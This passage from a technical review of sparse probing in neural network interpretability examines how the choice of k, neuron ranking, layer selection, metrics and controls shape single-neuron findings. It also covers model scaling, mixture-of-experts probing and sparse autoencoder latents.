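is enough. They also prove that no arrangement can do much better, because $d$ must grow at least as fast as $\frac{s^2}{\log s}\log\frac{M}{s}$. Nonlinear methods need only about $s\log\frac{M}{s}$. The same lower bound applies when the features are on or off and the readout only has to classify them, as a sparse probe does.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million features with 100 present at once. Nonlinear recovery would take about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, which is more than the 16,384 neurons in a layer of Pythia 6.9B. These figures are rough because they set the formulas' unknown constants to one. The bound also requires every feature to be readable in every allowed combination, so probes might still read many features from a narrower layer in most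 texts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with another method on artificial activations with known features. The other method learns the feature directions from unlabelled activations, then searches separately for a few features that reproduce each input's activations. They trained probes on some combinations of features and tested them on combinations missing from the training data. On these new combinations, with up to 500 features, a classifier using the features found by the second method was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for the linear probe. When the method was given the true directions, its accuracy was about 97%. In an example with three features in two dimensions, the linear probe failed for one feature even on combinations from its training data.

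The difference was much smaller on real language models. Across eight text classification tasks on residual-stream activations in Gemma 2 2B, the search method averaged 95.8% and a linear probe on the raw activations averaged 95.6%. In Pythia 70M, the averages were 92.4% and 92.2%. The test texts were similar to the training texts, so these results don't show how the methods would handle new combinations. But they suggest that for common labels such as topic or sentiment, linear probes miss little of what the search method can recover.

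When a dense linear probe does poorly, a researcher can try a nonlinear classifier. But if the nonlinear classifier succeeds, the layer may represent only simpler features, from which the classifier computed the label itself. The linear probe may also have failed because the label did not match the feature that the model represents linearly. Gurnee and colleagues describe a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes could find the colour of the piece on each square, but linear probes could not. Later work found a linear representation by labelling each piece according to whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

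## How the choice of k and of procedure creates or hides single-neuron results

Two studies of the same model can give different answers about whether a feature has a dedicated neuron or is spread over dozens. They may have reported results for different values of $k$, or chosen their neurons, layers and test data differently.

### Reporting one value of k

The three codes worked out earlier, with one dedicated neuron, 64 equal neurons, or one strong neuron and 28 weak ones, all score 0.977 at $k=64$, so a reader given only that value could not distinguish them. At $k=1$ the code with equal neurons is easy to identify because it scores 0.60, but a reader could easily mistake the strong neuron's 0.93 for the score of a dedicated neuron that makes a few errors.

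*NeuroActiSep* uses as many neurons in its main hallucination probes as the residual stream has entries, which is several thousand in the models it tested. At that size, random sets of neurons were competitive with the selected ones, so a researcher who tested only large sets might conclude that all neurons are about equally useful.

Some studies summarize the curve with one number, the smallest $k$ at which accuracy is within some tolerance of the dense probe's. The table shows this number for the three codes.

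| Allowed gap to the dense probe | One dedicated neuron | 64 equal neurons | One strong and 28 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 | 55 | 20 |
| 2 points | 1 | 48 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 34 | 1 |

The mixed code looks distributed with a tolerance of one point, because it needs 20 neurons, but looks dedicated with a tolerance of five points, because it then needs only one. A small tolerance also makes the rule sensitive to noise. On 500 test examples, an accuracy of 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance alone could change the required number of neurons by several.

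Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead chose the stopping point by looking at a plot. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained k-sparse probes mostly on the latents of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active units from a large learned dictionary. They concluded that performance generally levels off at about 10 latents. But performance for one type of autoencoder had not begun to level off even between 10 and 50, and another reader might choose a different number from the same plot. The ranking of the autoencoders depended less on $k$, mostly staying the same up to $k=50$.

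### Shortlists and rankings

Shortlisting neurons before probing can exclude a dedicated neuron. Gurnee and colleagues shortlisted 1,024 neurons in each layer by mean difference, which can rank a noisy neuron above a much better detector whose activation varies less. If 1,024 noisier neurons have larger mean differences than a dedicated one, the dedicated neuron never enters the probe, and the curve shows only the accuracy that the noisier neurons achieve.

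Ranking by the F-statistic avoids this problem because it takes the variation within each class into account. With two classes of $n_+$ and $n_-$ examples, it is

$$F_j = \frac{n_+\,n_-}{n_+ + n_-}\; d_j^2$$

where $d_j$ is the neuron's separation, calculated with the standard deviation pooled over both classes. Gurnee and colleagues tried this ranking too, and its average scores were within 0.001 of those for mean differences at every $k$ from 1 to 8. That suggests scale rarely matters much among the neurons on the shortlist. It can't show what the shortlist left out, because the F-statistic ranked only neurons that had already passed it.

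Optimal sparse probing searched only 50 neurons, which form 1,225 pairs. If the search finishes, the pair it finds is provably the best of those 1,225, but there may be a better one among the millions of other pairs in the layer.

The ranking rule also affects the accuracy measured at $k=1$. In the Pythia experiments, ranking neurons by the weights of a penalised dense probe did slightly worse than ranking by mean difference at $k=1$ but better from $k=3$ onwards. Mueller and colleagues found the opposite, with the penalised probe choosing better units at low $k$ and mean difference generally overtaking it between $k=5$ and $k=10$. The two studies used different models, data and units, so neither result gives a general rule for choosing between the two ranking methods.

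A curve also depends on the classifier that combines the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier by pairing every ranking with two classifiers, a linear one and one that models each unit's activations as normally distributed. They used three ranking methods, the reverse of each, and a random order, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half of these, the best-first rankings beat the random one, which beat the worst-first ones, as expected.

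In the rest, the classifier mattered more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier with a random or worst-first ranking beat the linear classifier with its own best-first ranking. In other cases, the Gaussian classifier's accuracy began to fall as $k$ grew, occasionally below the score from always guessing the most common label. It fell because the classifier was fitting normal distributions to activations that didn't follow them, not because the units had lost information.

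### Redundant neurons

Selection rules also differ in how they treat duplicate neurons. Suppose a layer has ten exact copies of a neuron with a separation of 2, and one independent neuron with a separation of 1.5, all with the same standard deviation. Mean-difference ranking selects the ten copies first, so accuracy stays at 0.84 up to $k=10$ and rises to 0.89 only at $k=11$. A search for the best pair selects one copy and the independent neuron, and reaches 0.89 at $k=2$. The first curve might suggest that one neuron supplies nearly all the information, and the second that only two neurons carry the feature.

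Ranking neurons by their weights in a dense probe can produce a third result, depending on the penalty used in training. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a stronger penalty on squared weights makes the probe more likely to select whole groups of correlated units. In the example, such a probe would divide the weight for the shared signal among the ten copies, so each copy could rank below the independent neuron. A 1-sparse probe would then use the independent neuron and score 0.77, even though any of the ten copies would be better. Removing a few neurons at a time and retraining after each cut reduces this problem, because the weight of the removed copies shifts to the remaining ones.

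Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the sparsest probe may miss important neurons that are redundant in the dataset. They recommend iterative pruning, which repeats the earlier check of excluding the best neuron and probing again until it has found all the important neurons. The original curve shows only how few neurons are enough together, and the list from pruning adds how many are enough alone.

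Another check is whether the probe selects the same neurons when the training data change. If several neurons carry the same information equally well, small differences in the data may decide which one it selects. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* repeated its selection 15 times for each text generator and measured the overlap between every pair of results as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 for random sets of the same size. The probe was therefore not choosing arbitrarily from a large pool of equivalent neurons, although stable selection doesn't rule out a redundant neuron that always ranks slightly lower.

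### Choosing layers and averaging features

Many studies report only the score from the best layer. If the researcher chooses that layer separately at each $k$, the curve may not match any single layer. Suppose an early layer has one informative neuron with a separation of 2, and a later layer has 64 neurons with a separation of 0.5 each. The early layer scores 0.84 at every $k$, while the later one rises from 0.60 at $k = 1$ to 0.977 at $k = 64$.

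A plot of the better layer's score at each $k$ stays at 0.84 up to $k=16$, then rises to 0.92 at $k=32$ and 0.977 at $k=64$. The neuron that scores well alone is in a different layer from the neurons that produce the higher scores, but the plot makes them look as if they were in the same layer. Plotting every layer separately avoids this, as does choosing one layer in advance and using it for the whole curve.

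Averaging over features can likewise make a set of dedicated neurons look like a distributed code. For example, every feature might have one dedicated neuron with an accuracy of 0.977, with no other neuron being informative. If the ranking puts the right neuron first for 60% of the features, among the first four for 80%, and among the first 16 for all of them, the average accuracy is 0.79 at $k=1$, 0.88 at $k=4$ and 0.977 at $k=16$. The average rises gradually, although each feature's curve is a single jump from 0.50 to 0.977. Plotting the individual curves would reveal this, as would reporting the share of features for which a single neuron nearly matches the dense probe's accuracy.

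### The best of half a million neurons

Searching through many neurons can produce an apparently informative one by chance. Suppose that none of the 524,288 neurons in Pythia 6.9B carries any information about a feature, and that a researcher has 100 examples of each class. If each neuron has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between its two class averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 0.1414$$

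Among that many independent neurons, the largest difference in either direction will be about 4.9 standard errors. On the data used to select it, the neuron's accuracy is then about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4.9 \times 0.1414}{2}\right) \approx 0.64$$

Its accuracy on new data is 0.50. With 5,000 examples of each class, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the apparent accuracy falls to 0.52.

The effect grows with the number of neurons the probe may use, because each adds its own chance difference. The table gives the approximate accuracy on the selection data, again for neurons that carry no information.

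| Examples per class | Best neuron | Best 64 neurons | Either, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

With 100 examples per class, the researcher would see a curve that climbs from 0.64 to 0.99 and could easily take it as evidence of a distributed code. Real neurons are correlated, so the effective number of candidates is smaller, but even with only 1,000 independent neurons, the best one would score about 0.60 on the same number of examples.

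Held-out data remove the effect only if the researcher doesn't use them to select neurons or to train the probe. A common mistake is to rank the neurons on the whole dataset and then split it to train and test the probe. On average, the selected neuron's chance difference is then present in both parts, so its held-out accuracy is still about 0.64.

The two parts must also be independent. When selecting neurons, *NeuroActiSep* kept all paraphrases of a fact in the same part of the data, so a neuron could not do well on held-out questions merely because it had responded to the same facts before. It then trained and tested its classifiers on other question-answering datasets without selecting the neurons again. If neurons chosen on one dataset also work on another, their success is unlikely to be due to chance, although both datasets might share an unintended clue.

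Choosing the best layer by its test score causes a smaller version of the same problem. If 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 0.50 and their test errors are independent, the best of them will score about 0.57 on 200 test examples and about 0.52 on 2,500. This inflation also makes a rising curve look flatter, because it is larger at the low end. On 200 examples, the standard error is 3.5 points at an accuracy of 0.50 but only 1.5 points at 0.95.

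A researcher can prevent this by splitting the data into three parts: one for ranking neurons and training probes, one for choosing the layer and any other settings, and one for a single final test. Gurnee and colleagues report the highest held-out score over up to 32 layers. This probably inflates the scores for compound words only slightly, because each has 10,000 examples.

### Floors and ceilings

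The choice of metric can also make a single neuron look better or worse than it is. A probe that labels every example positive gets a baseline F1 of 0.67 with balanced classes, but only 0.33 when 20% of examples are positive.

Subtracting the floor does not fully solve the problem, because the share of positives affects every score above it too. For a probe with recall $r$ that wrongly flags a share $f$ of the negatives,

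$$F_1 = \frac{2\,r\,q}{r\,q + q + f\,(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of positives. A neuron with $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$ has an F1 of 0.80 on balanced data, 0.62 with 20% positives and 0.47 with 11%. Mueller and colleagues balanced their training data by discarding examples from the larger class, while Gurnee and colleagues kept between 11% and 50% positives and adjusted the class weights instead. F1 curves from studies that differ in this way are not comparable as they stand. But if a study gives $r$, $f$ and $q$ at each $k$, readers can use the formula to recalculate its curve for another share of positives, as long as the probe's threshold stays the same.

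An easy task creates the opposite problem, because the first neuron leaves almost no room for accuracy to improve. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.98 at $k=1$ to 0.995 at $k=64$. The curve looks flat, although the larger probe makes only a quarter as many errors and the squared separation has grown from about 17 to 27. Using harder negative examples or plotting the logistic loss makes the contribution of the other neurons easier to see.

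Errors in the labels can also lower the highest F1 a probe can reach. Gurnee and colleagues labelled their programming-language files with an automatic classifier and kept those it labelled with more than 90% confidence. If some of those labels were wrong, even a perfect detector of the language would score below 1. Its curve of F1 against k would level off early, at a height that depends on the labels rather than the neurons.

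### Overfitting at large k

Adding neurons cannot make the best possible probe worse, but it can make a trained probe worse, because the probe has to estimate more weights from the same examples. For a simple probe that weights independent neurons by their measured separations, accuracy on new data is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D_k^2}{2\sqrt{D_k^2 + 4k/n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, half of them positive. The term $4k/n$ comes from random errors in the weights.

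Suppose one dedicated neuron in a layer of 1,024 has a separation of 4. With 200 training examples, a probe on that neuron scores 0.977, while a probe on the whole layer scores 0.907. With 8,000 examples, the whole-layer probe scores 0.976. A curve that peaks at a small $k$ and then falls may therefore reflect only a small training set. A stronger penalty on the weights reduces this drop in accuracy.

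Overfitting also distorts rules that compare sparse probes with the dense one. If the 64 equal neurons are in a layer of 1,024 and there are 200 training examples, the dense probe again scores 0.907. Even with a perfect ranking, a sparse probe would need only 28 neurons to come within one point of that score, compared with 55 when the dense probe scored 0.977. The number falls because overfitting lowers the dense probe's score, even though the code is no sparser than before.

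### Control tasks at each k

A probe may also perform well by memorising which words go with which label. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired real tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, with control tasks. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

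Hewitt and Liang tested probes for 45 part-of-speech tags on the first layer of ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the second probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real task might come from its greater capacity and not from the representation.

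Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Word identity was apparently easier to read from the first layer, and the probe may have used it to guess the part of speech.

For a sparse probe, the control should be run at every $k$, because the probe gains capacity as $k$ grows and the control score may rise with it. A probe with one neuron and one threshold can only divide the vocabulary into two groups, so it can memorise very little, which Gurnee and colleagues count as an advantage of sparse probes. If the real and control curves rise together, the gain may come from memorised words and not from more neurons that carry the feature. Antverg and Belinkov measured selectivity as $k$ increased and found that, beyond a certain $k$, the linear classifier was more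 selective than the Gaussian one in all 156 combinations, so some of the Gaussian classifier's higher accuracy probably came from memorising.

A control must match whatever the probe could exploit. Giving each word a random tag, for example, would make little sense for a probe that predicts the language of a passage. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a chain-of-thought hidden state would succeed. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

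Control tasks remain a standard baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the answer to concerns about probe capacity. But a high control score doesn't always mean that the probe memorised too much. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, although a separate test had suggested that it was less able than other probes to learn a task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random labels. If the representation makes word identity easy to read, the probe can use that information to learn the labels.

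*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used a simpler control, shuffling the labels across all examples and averaging the results over ten shuffles. Shuffling removes every real connection between activations and labels, so it can reveal errors in the procedure. For sparse probes, the researcher should repeat the whole procedure with the shuffled labels, including the shortlist, the ranking and the choice of layer. In the example with 100 examples per class, a sound procedure would give about 0.50 accuracy, while one that ranked the neurons on the test data would give about 0.64.

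How large the advantage of selected neurons appears depends on the baseline. Random neurons are another possible baseline, but Gurnee and colleagues used random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer when they compared models of different sizes. In the earlier example of one dedicated neuron among 64, a single random mixture scores about 0.58, compared with 0.51 for a single random neuron, because every mixture contains a little of the dedicated neuron's signal.

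### What a study should report

A study should report scores from $k=1$ up to the full layer, in a table as well as a plot, for each layer or for one layer chosen without using the test data. It should give the recall, false-positive rate and share of positives with each score. If it averages a curve over features, it should also show the individual curves, or at least the spread at each $k$.

A study should report the shortlist size, the ranking rule, the classifier and its penalty, the number of training examples, and which data the researcher used for each choice. The plot should include curves for random neurons and for shuffled labels, with error bars from repeated data splits. If the study claims that a feature has a dedicated neuron, it should also report how often the selection procedure picks that neuron and how well the probe does without it.

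Finally, the study should identify the selected neurons by model, layer and index. For example, Gurnee and colleagues list the neuron that responds to "return" in Go code as number 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B, so anyone can load the model and test that neuron on other text.

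## How model size and expert routing change the curve

Researchers can also keep the probing procedure fixed and change the model. If a larger model, or one with a different architecture, scores higher at $k=1$, it may concentrate its features in fewer neurons. But the models also differ in how many neurons there are to choose from, and sometimes in the test tokens used, so the comparison may be unequal even when the procedure looks the same.

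### From 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Gurnee and colleagues ran their sweep from $k=256$ down to $k=1$ on all seven Pythia models, which were trained on the same data. On average, representations became sparser as the models grew, but the trend differed between kinds of feature.

Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser as models grew, and some of these features had a good single neuron only in the larger models. Representations of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, which surprised the researchers. For some of the simplest plain-text features, the smallest models had the sparsest representations. For other features, good single neurons appeared at some sizes more or less at random.

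Larger models also have more neurons to search, about 43 times as many in Pythia 6.9B as in Pythia 70M, and a larger pool alone can raise the best neuron's score. Pool size can't be the whole explanation, because the pool grew by the same factor for every kind of feature. Scores for compound words had little room to improve, but scores for parts of speech probably had more and still barely moved.

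### Rarer features and split neurons

Gurnee and colleagues propose two causes that work against each other. The first is that larger models learn rarer features. This idea comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete units, and that the network learns the most frequently needed ones first.

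The theory also explains why a model's loss falls as a power of its size. Suppose that the $n$-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $n^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that every missing skill costs the same each time it is needed. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills then has a remaining loss proportional to

$$\sum_{m>n} m^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

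With $\alpha = 0.5$, a model needs four times as many skills to halve this loss, and the added skills are all rarer than those it already had. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to divide its behaviour into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow a power law of the kind the theory predicts.

On this account, even Pythia 70M has learned parts of speech and common compound words, so more neurons change little. An athlete's sport matters for far fewer tokens, and only a larger model learns to represent it. However, the theory describes which skills a model learns, not how many neurons it uses for each. A small model might represent a fact across many neurons, and a larger one might represent it in a single neuron. A researcher can distinguish this case from one where the small model never learned the fact by comparing probe accuracy at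 small and large $k$. If accuracy on the small model is low at $k=1$ but high at $k=256$, the small model already encodes the fact.

The second cause is neuron splitting, in which several narrow neurons in a larger model replace one coarse neuron in a smaller one. Researchers had already seen apparent cases, such as a neuron for hexadecimal text that was replaced by neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. In a hypothetical example from Gurnee and colleagues, a small model has one neuron for all words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

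Suppose a small model has one neuron that perfectly detects all capitalised tokens, while a larger model has three narrower neurons that each perfectly detect one group of them, and the groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of these tokens. A probe for capitalised tokens has an F1 of 1.0 at $k=1$ in the small model. In the larger model, it has an F1 of 0.67 with one neuron, 0.89 with two and 1.0 with three. The larger model needs more neurons to reach the same F1, even though each neuron is dedicated to a single group. A probe for Python constants, with other capitalised words as negatives, would show the opposite trend, because the small model's neuron can't separate the two and the larger model has a neuron that can.

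Whether a feature seems to become sparser as models grow can therefore depend on how broad its label is. For the same reason, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a dataset designed for a model of one size may not suit another. They suggest testing for splitting directly, by training a probe to predict the coarse neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower neurons. If the neuron has split, the probe should predict its activation well on the same text. A good fit would be much stronger evidence of splitting than a change in the average curve.

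### Sparse probes on mixture-of-experts models

In a Pythia model, every token passes through the whole MLP of each layer. Researchers call such models dense, a use of the word unrelated to dense probes. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP with many separate ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

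where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the weight the router gives it. If a layer has $N$ experts and uses $N_A$ of them for each token, a smaller ratio $N_A/N$ means sparser routing.

Herbst and colleagues asked whether this design makes neurons less polysemantic. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 features: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX features, 20 code features and 10 plain-text features. For each feature they collected 5,000 tokens, half positive and half negative. They ranked neurons by mean difference and trained probes on every layer of each dense model and every expert of each mixture-of-experts model. They reported the best result for each $k$ from 1 to 64.

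Models were matched by the number of parameters each uses per token. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on a given token, was paired with the dense OLMo-1B. The experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron ($k=1$). The dense models lagged most at that point and recovered some of the difference as $k$ grew. In all four categories, nearly every feature scored higher in the mixture-of-experts model than in its dense counterpart, and the experts' scores varied less from feature to feature.

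OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters on each token. Herbst and colleagues treat this as a control for total size, since both models have about 7 billion parameters. Among the mixture-of-experts models, those with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

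Herbst and colleagues infer from these curves that sparse routing reduces superposition. The April 2026 preprint calls polysemanticity "a direct function of the routing sparsity", while the version in the ICML 2026 proceedings reports only "a systematic relationship". The weaker wording is easier to defend because the experts and the dense models were not given the same test.

### Testing only the tokens that reach an expert

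For each expert, Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it. They argue that this measures what the expert represents in its own part of the computation, and acknowledge that the router has already coarsely sorted the tokens. This makes sense for studying what a neuron does inside its expert, but it can make the comparison with dense models unfair. For example, a neuron that activates on both digits and capital letters is a poor detector of digits in a dense model, but it would be a perfect one in an expert that never receives capitals.

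The filter can also unbalance the classes. Herbst and colleagues balanced the 5,000 tokens before filtering them and don't mention rebalancing them afterwards. If the router sends an expert 30% of the 2,500 positives but only 5% of the 2,500 negatives, the expert receives 750 positives and 125 negatives. A probe that labels every token positive then has an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.67 on the balanced tokens. Choosing the expert with the highest F1 would favour experts like this one. The F1 axis in the published comparison of routing ratios runs from 0.90 to 1.00, so a baseline of 0.92 could account for much of a single neuron's apparently high score.

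Such an imbalance is likely, because Herbst and colleagues found that the mix of tokens an expert receives in OLMoE consistently differs from the average for its layer. One expert in the last layer is active inside LaTeX formatting blocks and promotes closing brackets, and several of the 58 probed features are LaTeX features. Reporting AUC, or the error rate in each class, would remove most of this problem.

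The filter also leaves out positives routed to other experts. If a neuron detects all 750 positives in the example without a false alarm, its F1 is 1.0 on the expert's own tokens, but over all 5,000 tokens its recall is 0.30 and its F1 is 0.46. Several experts might each have a neuron for part of the feature. The feature would then be distributed across the layer, but each expert's curve would still be flat. Herbst and colleagues counted the experts that came within 95% of the best one's F1 on each feature, but that count doesn't show what share of the positives each expert received.

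A fairer test would set a neuron's activation to zero whenever its expert is not chosen, let the probe pick $k$ neurons from anywhere in the layer, and score the probe on all tokens. A researcher could also probe the dense model on only the tokens that reached the winning expert. If the dense model's score at $k=1$ rose nearly to the expert's, the filtering of tokens would explain most of the gap between them.

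### Choosing among thousands of experts

Taking the best result also favours models with more experts. The table uses the dimensions Herbst and colleagues list for six of their models. The last column is the average number of test tokens per MLP or expert after the filter and the 75/25 split.

| Model | Experts active per token | MLPs or experts to choose from | Neurons in each | Test tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
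| OLMo-1B | dense | 16 | 8,192 | 1,250 |
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 11,008 | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | 9,728 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 14,336 | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 768 | 78 |

At $k=1$, each MLP or expert contributes one neuron, the one with the largest mean difference, so OLMo-7B has 32 chances to find a good detector and OLMoE has 1,024. If a noisy neuron outranks a better one in a dense layer, the probe never tests the better one, but in a mixture-of-experts model, another expert may still have a good neuron. A researcher could reduce this advantage by dividing each dense layer into random blocks the size of an expert and taking the best block.

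Small test sets make the advantage larger. Herbst and colleagues score all probes on held-out tokens but describe no separate validation set, so they seem to have chosen the best expert using the same test scores they report. Suppose every one-neuron probe in both Qwen models has a true accuracy of 0.90 and test errors are independent. The best of 36 layers in Qwen3-4B would score about 0.92 on 1,250 tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, there would be about an 81% chance that at least one of the 6,144 experts classifies all 78 of its tokens correctly. The real difference is probably smaller because errors are correlated across experts, but it would still raise and flatten the curve, as a dedicated neuron would.

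This also weakens the evidence about routing ratios. Across all six mixture-of-experts models, sparser routing goes with more experts to choose from and fewer test tokens per expert, so the ratio and the selection effect vary together. Mixtral is also the only model with the densest routing, and its dense partner, Pythia 12B, comes from an older family without gated MLPs, so the two differ in more than routing.

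Herbst and colleagues argue that taking the best layer lets them estimate the upper limit of interpretability in both architectures without the risk of looking in the wrong place. This is a good reason to search every layer and expert, but not to report the same score used to select the best one.

### From flatter curves to less superposition

Even if the experts kept their advantage in a fairer test, the curves would show only that features align better with single neurons. They would not show that the layer represents fewer features. The hypothesis that routing reduces superposition comes from small artificial models, where researchers can count the features. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained such models to compress a list of features into a few hidden dimensions and then reconstruct it.

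They measured superposition by the number of features per dimension, which for a dense model is

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden dimensions and $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. A fully represented feature contributes about 1 to that sum, so 30 such features in 20 dimensions would give 1.5. With 100 features, a dense model with 20 dimensions had the highest ratio. Dividing the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts brought it progressively lower, towards one feature per dimension.

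This comparison kept the share of active experts between 20% and 25%, so it tests the effect of having more and smaller experts, not of sparser routing. The mixture-of-experts models represented fewer features than the dense model and reconstructed their input less well, although the difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

Chaudhari and colleagues call a model more monosemantic when its features interfere less, whether or not those features align with neurons. The hidden dimensions in their models have no privileged basis, because no nonlinearity acts on them, so a sparse probe could find a distributed code there even without superposition. The toy result and the language-model curves therefore measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

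Neuron count, a simpler difference between the models, could also matter. OLMoE has 65,536 neurons in each layer and OLMo-7B has 11,008, although their total parameter counts are similar. If both represent about the same number of features, more of those features could have their own neuron in OLMoE. That would be a real reduction in superposition, but it could come from the larger number of neurons rather than from sparse routing. Comparing models with equal numbers of neurons and different routing ratios would help separate these effects.

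Researchers also disagree about how coherent a whole expert is. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe each expert in one sentence, based on 20 of the texts to which the expert contributed most, then tested the description on further examples. In the three models they labelled, the descriptions of most experts had an F1 above 0.8. But the positive examples used to write and test each description all came from the 40 texts to which the expert contributed most, so the scores may overstate how coherent the expert is across its full range.

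*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that experts instead serve many unrelated subjects. For each expert in one late layer of OLMoE and one late layer of gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder latents that best predict when the router chooses that expert. They then grouped short descriptions of the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert covered a single subject, its 20 latents would fall into one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. On average, an expert's latents fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, so the experts had some common theme but covered a wide range.

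The two findings may be partly compatible. An expert that closes brackets could have latents for code, mathematics and bibliographies, and Lasy and colleagues might place these in different clusters even though the task is the same. An expert that handles varied subjects also need not have polysemantic neurons, because with 1,024 neurons, it could use different ones for each subject. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that some superposition probably remains within experts and may also occur between them. Probes that read one expert at a time cannot detect superposition between experts.

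## Curves over the latents of sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers who find a layer's neurons too polysemantic can replace them with units learned from the activations of a finished model. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It turns a vector of activations $a$ into a much longer list of latents $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

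Each latent adds a fixed direction, one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training penalises reconstruction errors and limits how many latents are active, in the hope that each latent will represent one feature. A transcoder has the same parts but predicts an MLP's output from its input. Sparse probes work on latents just as they do on neurons, but the curve then depends on what the autoencoder learned as well as on the model, so a rise in accuracy beyond $k=1$ has more possible causes.

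### Two numbers called k

Many autoencoders use the Top-K rule, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Papers call the number of latents kept $k$, but it is different from the $k$ of a sparse probe, which limits how many latents the classifier may read. Other autoencoders let the number of active latents vary from input to input, and papers report its average as $L_0$. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, set it according to how complex the text seems to be, and in one example it ranged from 103 to 394.

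Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 latents, of which 60 are active on each input. A 1-sparse probe uses the same latent for every text, even though that latent is zero on most texts. A 128-sparse probe can put weight on 128 latents, but at most 60 of them are non-zero on any one input. Changing $k$, the number of latents the probe can use, requires fitting a new logistic regression, while changing the number of active latents normally requires training another autoencoder.

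### Probe scores as a test of autoencoders

Gao and colleagues used one-latent probes to check whether an autoencoder had found features that people would expect a language model to have. They collected 61 yes-or-no datasets on features such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each dataset they fitted a logistic regression to every latent separately and recorded the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(w z_i+b) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i+b)\big)\big]$$

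Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y$ is the label, and $z_i$ is the latent's value before the Top-K rule sets any latents to zero. This procedure tries every latent, so it avoids the risk that a shortlist ranked by mean difference will leave out the best one.

On GPT-2 small, latents did substantially better than single coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates are a weak baseline, since they are largely arbitrary and there are only 768 of them. Autoencoders with more latents generally did better, though this may be partly because there were more latents to choose from. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

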